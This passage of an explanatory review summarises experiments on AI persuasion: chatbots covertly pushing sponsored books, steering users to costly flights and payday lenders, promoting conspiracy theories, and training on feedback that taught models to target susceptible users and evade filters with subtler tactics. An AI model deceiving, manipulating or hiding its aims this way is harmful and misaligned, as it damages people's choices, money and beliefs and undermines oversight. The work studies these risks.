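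A better test would separate the effect of responding to what a person says from the effect of having a profile of them. It would compare three chatbots that make the same number of claims. The first would give a fixed list of arguments regardless of the person's replies, the second would respond freely, and the third would respond freely and also have a profile. If the second were clearly more persuasive than the first, but the third were barely more persuasive than the second, then tailoring arguments to the conversation would be powerful even though profiles added little.

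## Shopping experiments with sponsored products

Most of the large conversation experiments measured what people thought about a policy or a candidate. Shopping experiments can also measure what people choose and whether they still want it afterwards, so they provide better evidence about harm. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked.

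### Choosing an e-book

The books came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and cost $7.40 on average. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others chatted with Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. For each person, software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored.

The researchers compared five ways of promoting these books. On the search page, sponsored books appeared at the top of the results without a label. In "chat placement", the chatbot showed five books at a time with their catalogue descriptions, and put the sponsored one first. In "chat persuasion", the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship.

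The other two versions changed how openly the chatbot promoted books. In one, participants got a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the other, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without their noticing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after disclosure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
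| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

One in five of the books people saw was sponsored, chosen at random, so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect. The rate with search was too close to 20% to show any effect. The rate with chat placement was slightly above chance, but not detectably higher than with search. Talking to a chatbot therefore made little difference until the chatbot was instructed to sell, which raised the rate by 34 percentage points.

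All five models could do this. Their rates in chat persuasion ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, but the differences between models could be due to chance. The instructions said that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made the models more likely to comply.

The labels did not clearly help. They lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, with an interval from 15 points lower to 4 points higher, so a useful effect is still possible. The researchers also ran the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the other three, so differences between the earlier and later recruits could have affected the comparison.

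### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In chat persuasion, 22.3% of participants noticed bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the overall score of 17.9%. Most participants who failed to identify the sponsored books had noticed no promotion, rather than naming the wrong books.

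Some people report bias whichever condition they are in. On the search page, 11.7% did, and the books they named were sponsored about as often as chance would predict. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias. That is not detectably higher, even though the chatbot nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with search.

The score of 35.1% in the labelled version is harder to interpret because the question was about bias, not about whether people noticed the labels. Someone can read the word "Sponsored" and still think the chatbot's advice is fair. Salvi and colleagues suggest that many participants did not connect the label with how the chatbot argued.

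Most ads that chatbot companies sell are labelled and separate from the answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026). The selling tested in the experiment was therefore more aggressive than most of these ads.

### Did the buyers lose anything?

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. They kept it about equally often in all five versions. The researchers argue that people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money, and they conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction.

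But the dollar is a poor test of whether persuasion left the reader worse off. Suppose a woman values her favourite of the five books at $4 and the sponsored one at $2. She would keep either book rather than take a dollar, but if the chatbot persuades her to choose the sponsored one, she is $2 worse off. To detect this loss, the researchers would have had to let participants swap the sponsored book for one of the others.

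More than 60% of participants in every version took the dollar. Most people evidently did not care much about the book they had picked, and choices that matter little are probably easier to redirect.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, showed people which books were sponsored, and let them decide again. This comes close to the test of regret on disclosure. After chat persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book took the dollar instead, and 5 people switched the other way. On the search page, 10 of about 133 took the dollar instead and 5 switched the other way, so some people change their minds when given a second chance.

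In each of the three persuasion versions, the share of people who kept their book dropped by about 5 percentage points after disclosure. Some of those who gave it up may have realised they would have preferred another book, while others may have still liked their choice but been annoyed at the trick. People who had already taken the dollar could not show regret by giving up the book, so the drop may also leave out some regret.

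The evidence is even weaker by the test of informed rejection, because participants learned who was promoting the book but nothing new about the book itself. They also had little to lose by the measured-loss test, because the books were free, well reviewed and chosen to match their requests. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect a shopper's choice, but weak evidence that this leaves the shopper worse off.

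An experiment could measure shoppers' losses in dollars if the sponsored products cost more than equally good alternatives. If shoppers spent their own money and every sponsored book cost $3 more, steering 34 more of every 100 shoppers to sponsored books would cost those 34 a total of $102, or about $1 per shopper across all 100. If the sponsored products were worse rather than more expensive, the experiment would need a different measure, such as whether people finished the book or would choose it again.

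Real shoppers might also resist more when they can see that the recommended product costs more. The participants had agreed not to look up the books elsewhere, but a careful buyer would look up a product like a washing machine. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote a product to the people most likely to want it, while this experiment chose the sponsored books at random.

### How the chatbots sold books

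Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' sales techniques into eleven strategies, six that made a book sound better and five that made one sound worse. In chat persuasion, the chatbots used glowing language about sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than about the others. They also connected sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, with lines such as "right up your alley". The chatbots rarely gave praise that was provably false.

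The chatbots also talked down the other books, adding caveats or warnings 55 percentage points more often and giving flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two strategies were most strongly associated with choosing the sponsored book, followed by personalisation, the only kind of praise with a clear association. Glowing language showed no clear association, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there was little variation to analyse.

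Personalisation was the only one of these strategies defined in terms of the buyer, and it relied entirely on what people typed. The researchers had asked participants about their age, education and reading habits, but the chatbots' instructions included none of this.

In the analysis, using personalisation for every sponsored book and no others was associated with an 11.8-percentage-point higher chance of choosing a sponsored book. Personalisation was actually used 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, so if the association were causal, personalisation would account for roughly 8 of the 34 points that persuasion added.

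That assumption is doubtful, because readers who reveal more about their tastes may also be easier to persuade. Personalisation also looked effective in *Personalized to Persuade* until the researchers added a group without it. The e-book experiment had no such group. When the chatbots had to conceal their aim, they personalised about half as much and sold fewer sponsored books, but they also described the other books more fully, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of personalisation either.

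### Whether models favour the sponsor

The e-book chatbots were directly instructed to sell. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder instruction and a product that clearly costs more. In the experiment, 23 models acted as a travel-booking assistant for a company that earns a commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. A simulated user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend either a sponsored flight or an alternative at little more than half the price.

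Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Although Claude Opus 4.5 favoured the sponsor fairly rarely here, it persuaded about two-thirds of readers when it acted as a bookseller with explicit orders. A model that mostly resists a mild instruction may therefore still follow a stronger one.

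The models also adjusted their recommendations to the user's apparent wealth. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose job and circumstances suggested they were well off, and 48.6% of the time to poorer ones. This form of tailoring changes which product the user hears about rather than the argument for it.

To separate the influences on a recommendation, Wu and colleagues fitted this formula:

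log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to what the extra cost means to the user, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's earnings. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. The formula treats an extra $500 as a smaller loss for a rich user than for a poor one, which may be a sensible view of welfare, but the rich user still pays $500 more and gets nothing for it.

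On average, models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when the user could afford neither.

In a second test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, but about 65% of the responses that mentioned the alternative did not disclose that it was sponsored.

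The clearest conflict with the user's interests involved payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. The user described serious money problems, and the model had instructions to promote certain lenders when "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time, so a model can generally follow an operator's instructions and still decline to recommend a harmful product.

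A mild incentive does not always bias a model. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a simulated shopping test from September 2026, found that a mild incentive had no effect. The assistant did harm only when it was explicitly told to leave out an important attribute that favoured the rival product. The simulation used invented preferences and one simple choice between two products, so it is weaker evidence than the flight tests.

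These tests involved no real buyers and measured only what models recommend, while the e-book experiment measured what people choose. Nobody can combine the two to estimate how many travellers would overpay, because people may be more willing to accept a chatbot's recommendation of a free novel than of a flight at twice the price.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight tests on ten open models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The researchers also tried adding a short request to the user's message:

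| Request | Sponsored flight recommended, open models | Sponsored flight recommended, OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

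The table request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. However, it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone produced most of the reduction. The researchers did not test a request for a table alone, so the title of their article overstates what they showed.

For GPT-4o, the user's table request worked better than an instruction from the company. Its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26% when the company told it to consider only the customer's interests, and to zero with the table request. Wu and colleagues had found that such company instructions could backfire. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time when told to serve only the customer.

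The exact rates depend on which model classifies the replies. GPT-4o classified 47% of the open models' original replies as recommending the sponsored flight, while two other models classified 65% and 71% of the same replies that way. With the table request, the rate was below 2% under all three classifiers, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of classifier.

The request works when the user knows what she wants and the model has all the options. A traveller who cares about price can ask for the cheapest flight, but a reader looking for a good novel has no such simple rule. A table also doesn't help if the company leaves the cheaper flights out of the list it gives the model.

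Maier and colleagues did not test the request on payday loans, where the models did worst. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 95.8% of theirs. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers searched the replies for certain words, including "payday loan", and so counted warnings as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that, since the overcount could be almost 10% even if they found no mistakes.

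### Can a shopping chatbot help buyers?

A chatbot can help someone facing thousands of products by turning a vague wish into a short list. Qiu and Mei point out that not all commercial influence is harmful, since people with little time may welcome a system that finds suitable products and summarises the evidence. But it is hard to distinguish this kind of help from advice that serves a sponsor.

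Economic theory offers some support for the optimistic view. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model a market that collects information about what earlier buyers looked at and how their purchases turned out. If AI makes searching easier and buyers examine products as closely as before, they gain more from their purchases after paying for them. The market also collects more information, which helps later buyers. But tools that give each buyer more information can leave buyers worse off in the long run if the market records only totals of what people inspect and buy.

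*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) adds that lower prices do not always benefit buyers. In its model, people who would have bought the same product anyway gain when an assistant's arrival lowers its price. Others switch to a product that is worth less to them, after subtracting its price, than the one they would have bought. Buyers as a group can therefore lose even if the assistant ranks every product accurately.

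The e-book experiment offers a small direct test, because the chatbot in its chat-placement version did not try to persuade anyone. People rated their experience with this chatbot 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the search page. However, they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to keep it instead of taking a dollar. They said they were slightly more likely to read it within a month, at 4.36 out of 5 compared with 4.25, but that difference could be due to chance.

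The chatbot made shopping more pleasant, but there was no clear sign that it found people better books. It may help buyers more when the options are hard to compare, as with laptops or insurance policies. These readers were choosing among popular novels and other well-reviewed books, and an ordinary search page may already be good enough for that.

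## Experiments on harmful beliefs and risky choices

The readers in the e-book experiment had little to lose. Other experiments have tried to persuade people to take financial risks, choose health supplements or believe conspiracy theories. These come closer to real harm, though researchers can't ethically cause much of it.

### Investments, supplements and public policy

Google DeepMind's Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They ran three studies in each country, one each on public policy, investment and health supplements.

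Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the investment studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the supplement studies, they chose between a stronger product with more risk of side effects and a milder one.

About a third of them then read six cards that together favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In some conversations, Gemini was told to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the others, it was told not to deceive people or invent information.

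The researchers then asked participants for their opinion again. People who had disagreed with the AI or the cards counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already agreed had to move at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. Finally, participants could donate some of their bonus payment to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds or swap it for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

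These are the odds ratios compared with the cards, so a figure above 1 means that Gemini did better:

| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Policy | Investment | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides | Persuade without deceiving | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| View grew stronger | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| View grew stronger | Persuade without deceiving | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
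| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Persuade without deceiving | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

Gemini clearly changed more opinions than the cards did on policy and investment. When it had instructions to manipulate, 65% of the people it tried to move to the other fund switched, compared with 35% of card readers. The effect on money was smaller in the same comparison, where 62% of the Gemini group and 52% of card readers invested some of their bonus. On policy, Gemini persuaded more people to agree to sign a petition, but the rise in donations could be due to chance.

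On supplements, Gemini persuaded more people to switch than the cards did, but only when it had instructions to manipulate. Without those instructions, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

One reason is that the supplement cards were unusually persuasive. In the supplement studies, Gemini strengthened the preferences of 59% of people when told to manipulate, and the cards did so for 58%. In the investment studies, the figures were 49% for Gemini and 17% for the cards. By that measure, Gemini was no less effective on health than on investment. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the supplement cards may have appealed to people because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards on the subject.

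### Does manipulation work better than ordinary persuasion?

Comparing Gemini with cards reveals little about manipulation, because a conversation differs from a card in many other ways. Comparing Gemini with and without instructions to manipulate is more informative. Those instructions made no detectable difference to any outcome on policy, but they helped Gemini strengthen people's choice of fund and change their choice of supplement.

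Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not. These rates are rough because the judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases.

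Using more of these tactics did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mainly when it was already failing to persuade someone.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with 233 people and a different design. Participants read about an imagined financial or emotional problem and rated four possible responses. One was the best, and the researchers had designed the other three to be harmful, such as buying a product that did not exist. Participants then discussed the problem with one of three chatbots. The first tried to help them, the second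 had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, about 60% of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot. The figure for the helpful chatbot is 28.3% in one part of the article and 35.8% in another, both much lower. In the emotional problems, about 42% of choices shifted with the manipulative chatbots and about 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics did not detectably change these rates, so a company could do damage just by giving a chatbot a bad goal. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

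### What invented products can show about real harm

The DeepMind experiments show that a conversation can change which product people prefer and, to a smaller extent, what they do with a few dollars. They do not show that anyone ended up worse off, because none of the funds or supplements was clearly the wrong choice. For example, someone who moved from the risky fund to the steady one may have made a good decision.

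Investing the bonus was not clearly a mistake either. In the American and British studies, participants could invest an extra dollar or pound, which would then double, stay the same or fall by half. Investing makes money on average if doubling is more than half as likely as halving. The money they invested is therefore a useful measure of how confident they were in their choice of funds, but it is not a loss.

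As with the books, a price difference would make the loss measurable. A researcher could offer two funds that differ only in their fees and refund the extra fees afterwards.

Sabour and colleagues included options that were worse for participants, but the choices were hypothetical. People may be more careful with their own money and may check whether a product exists. On the other hand, participants had no relationship with the chatbot and no urgent need for its advice, and a real customer with either could be easier to mislead.

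There is also little evidence that companies steer people this way on health. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, found few direct studies of whether health chatbots favour their owners' products or services, and none that established that they do. One study they reviewed found language models' answers less commercially biased than ordinary search results. Wójcik and colleagues warn that a chatbot could give sound medical advice and still steer patients by putting its owner's clinic one click away.

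### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories can measure harm more directly, because most of the theories are false, so believing them more strongly usually makes a person's beliefs less accurate. In the first well-known study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth on average, and that this reduction lasted at least two months.

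Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

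| Model | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and its standard safeguards made no clear difference. GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it. People assigned to GPT-5.2 with that instruction believed the theory 14 points less afterward.

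Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction but still raised belief. A model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context that would make the facts look innocent.

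Making more false claims did not make the newer models more persuasive. About 89% of Gemini's claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief in the theories more. This is consistent with the political conversations, in which false claims did not seem to add to persuasion.

After the conversation, another copy of the model corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than when they started. This comes close to the test of informed rejection, since people gave up the belief once they had the missing facts. But the correction was also a conversation with a persuasive AI, so it may have done more than supply facts. It also came immediately, whereas a person misled at home might never be corrected.

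Changes in belief did not translate equally into what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a practice social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may believe a theory more but still hesitate to support it publicly.

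All these conversations dealt with a theory the person had chosen, and none of the comparisons included an untailored argument. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether more tailoring would help among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The AI checked the specific claim each person made, and in one version it also tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

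This matches the small benefit of personalisation in the political conversations. The strongest believers changed the most, which is hopeful, though their beliefs also had the most room to weaken.

### Learning to distrust a bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people seldom notice without help that a chatbot is often wrong, although noticing might protect them. In one experiment, students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5. For four questions in a row, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. It then tried to talk each student out of a correct answer that the student was confident about.

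When the researchers revealed the right answer after each question, students learned whether to trust the model. It talked 67% of them out of the correct answer if it had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These students had resisted many of the model's earlier false arguments, but that did not make them more suspicious of it.

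The students earned nothing for being right and may not have cared much about the answers. Still, feedback is often slow or missing in ordinary life. Someone who believes a false story about an election, for example, may never learn that it is false.

### Harmful targeting that nobody asked for

In the experiments described so far, a person told the model to persuade or mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can also learn to do this from training. Companies collect ratings such as a thumbs-up and can use them to train models to give more of the answers people like, but some people like answers that are bad for them.

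Williams and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated users. In one test, users described a personal problem to a chatbot. Most gave high ratings to sound advice, but 2% gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise this 2% from their descriptions of themselves and encouraged harmful habits only in them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

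This is a harmful form of personalisation, and the usual measurements could easily miss it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language failed to distinguish the 2% model from the original. Average effects could also hide the harm. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users by 40 points and had no effect on the rest, its average effect would be only 0.8 points, which would look harmless in a large experiment.

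The remedies only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to stop the harm. Filtering out bad conversations with another model often helped, but it could also lead the trained model to use subtler tactics. In a test where a booking tool failed, for instance, the model trained with this filter stopped falsely claiming to have made the booking and began talking users out of the trip.

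The main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how the susceptible users would rate each answer, so the experiment shows what a model would learn if such users exist and the company trains on their ratings, but not how common those users are.

Later work supports parts of this account. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Misleading content increased in most of their tests, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. One model's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's rate fell. In the sales test, one model's misrepresentation rate rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

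Real users sometimes give high ratings to answers that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages written by Claude, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

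OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem in a commercial model. An update to GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and the company began withdrawing it after three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This supports the idea that optimising a model for approval can make it harmful, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible users, and none of the later studies shows a commercial chatbot doing so.

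### Who is most at risk

Some people are much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated the gap in belief between people who heard arguments for a theory and people who heard arguments against it. The gap was 39 points among the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points among the least persuadable quarter. A dishonest persuader could therefore benefit from choosing whom to talk to, even if rewriting the argument for each person added nothing.

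Trust in AI is the most consistent warning sign that a person may be misled. In the conspiracy experiments, each additional standard deviation of trust widened the gap by 5.4 points. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested misleading explanations for an AI's answers and also found that people who already trusted AI were easier to mislead. Trust also makes people more receptive to accurate information, so reducing it would have a drawback. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

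The evidence on age is mixed. *When AI Persuades* found that susceptibility fell with age, while Costello and colleagues found no reliable link. Neither finding supports the common assumption that older people are easier to fool, and neither covers children or people with dementia.

Education gave some protection in both studies, though the effect in the conspiracy experiments was small. Jones and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at first, but were no better at resisting the AI's false arguments. Students who enjoyed thinking hard about problems resisted better, as did those who were more confident in their original answer.

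Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money on policy and health. But these figures combine people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards, so they do not show that Indians are more susceptible to AI. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate or try a supplement.

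Susceptibility also depends on the situation, so someone who ignores a chatbot's advice on most days might follow it when frightened or in a hurry. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted at least a week, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure.

Much less is known about people in distress. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. They also found a possible link with unemployment, but it could be due to chance. They excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment upsetting, so the most vulnerable people did not take part. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, and potentially harmful exchanges were more common when users seemed vulnerable. That could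 mean vulnerable people receive worse answers, or that they ask about subjects where bad answers are more likely.

No experiment seems to have measured how easily a chatbot can persuade people in a mental health crisis to act against their own interests, and it would be hard to run one ethically. Researchers could safely test part of the question by sending chatbots pairs of messages that are identical except for a hint of distress, then comparing the advice they give. The flight-booking tests used a similar method with signs of wealth.

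## Field experiments with people who did not come to be persuaded

Most of the experiments described so far paid people to read a message or hold a conversation that the researchers had arranged. In ordinary life, a persuader also has to bring up the subject, and people can ignore it or talk about something else. Field experiments include this obstacle because they study people going about their own affairs. Two such experiments used language models, one on a purpose-built chatbot platform and one on Reddit. Older trials of political campaigns show how large an effect to expect.

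### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with features much like ChatGPT's and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The experiment included 3,160 of them, about one in 1,600. For the first four weeks, they did paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning trips, and came to trust it slightly more.

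The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 of them to spend eight weeks using a version of the chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents. It could bring up UBI only once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on a related topic, such as jobs or taxes.

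The other 1,738 people used the ordinary chatbot. The researchers also assigned 632 of them to one conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. About four in five of those 632 took the survey. Everyone had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information, but they did not know the subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
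|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The overt conversation was about ten times as effective. The covert effect of 0.034 is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had chosen in advance, and its 95% interval extends to zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

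### What the assistant knew about its users

The researchers asked participants who already used another chatbot to have that chatbot write a "handoff document" describing their instructions, preferences and past conversations. The new chatbot received this document along with its own instructions, so it could start with a profile that another company's system had built. It argued against the opinion each participant had given in earlier surveys.

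This is closer to a familiar assistant than the chatbots in the survey experiments, which usually had a few demographic facts at most. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the profile helped, because people in every group could provide one and no group had a persuasive chatbot without it. The secret instruction also didn't include using the profile when arguing about UBI. The 0.034 already includes any benefit from the profile, so the profile made little difference to this kind of persuasion.

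### Why the hints did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected the covert chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone who used it, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. The researchers then put an economic news story at the top of the daily digest and added suggested questions about the economy to the home page for users in every group. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the covert group. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

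The chatbot would have had even fewer opportunities to discuss other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

If the chatbot had no effect on the 40% who never saw a mention of UBI, the effect on the others follows from a simple division:

effect per person exposed = average effect ÷ share exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

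Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side. The covert instruction raised the share of people exposed by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of 0.068 per person exposed. That is less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Low exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between the overt and covert effects.

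Much of the remaining gap may come from how little the chatbot said about UBI. The sentences that named it came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one. This fits the account of Chen and colleagues, who divide persuasion into two steps, exposure to a message and acceptance of it. Most people saw few hints or none, and the hints did little to persuade those who saw them.

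Hearing more hints did not clearly increase persuasion. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but opinions did not shift detectably more in the first group. The comparison is imprecise, so extra hints could still make persuasion substantially more effective.

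Timing also exaggerates the gap. Participants answered the UBI questions right after the overt conversation, but many of the covert hints were weeks old by then. Among people whose conversations in the previous 24 hours had included an opening to mention UBI, the covert effect was 0.14 per person exposed, about two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, and these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

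Nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted, because the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey when the covert effect was so small. In the earlier British experiments, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o fell from about 9 points to 3.2 within a month. If the effect of the overt UBI conversation faded at the same rate, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.13 standard deviations. One overt conversation would then still have about twice the effect per person reached of eight weeks of covert hints.

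### A covert test with a guaranteed subject

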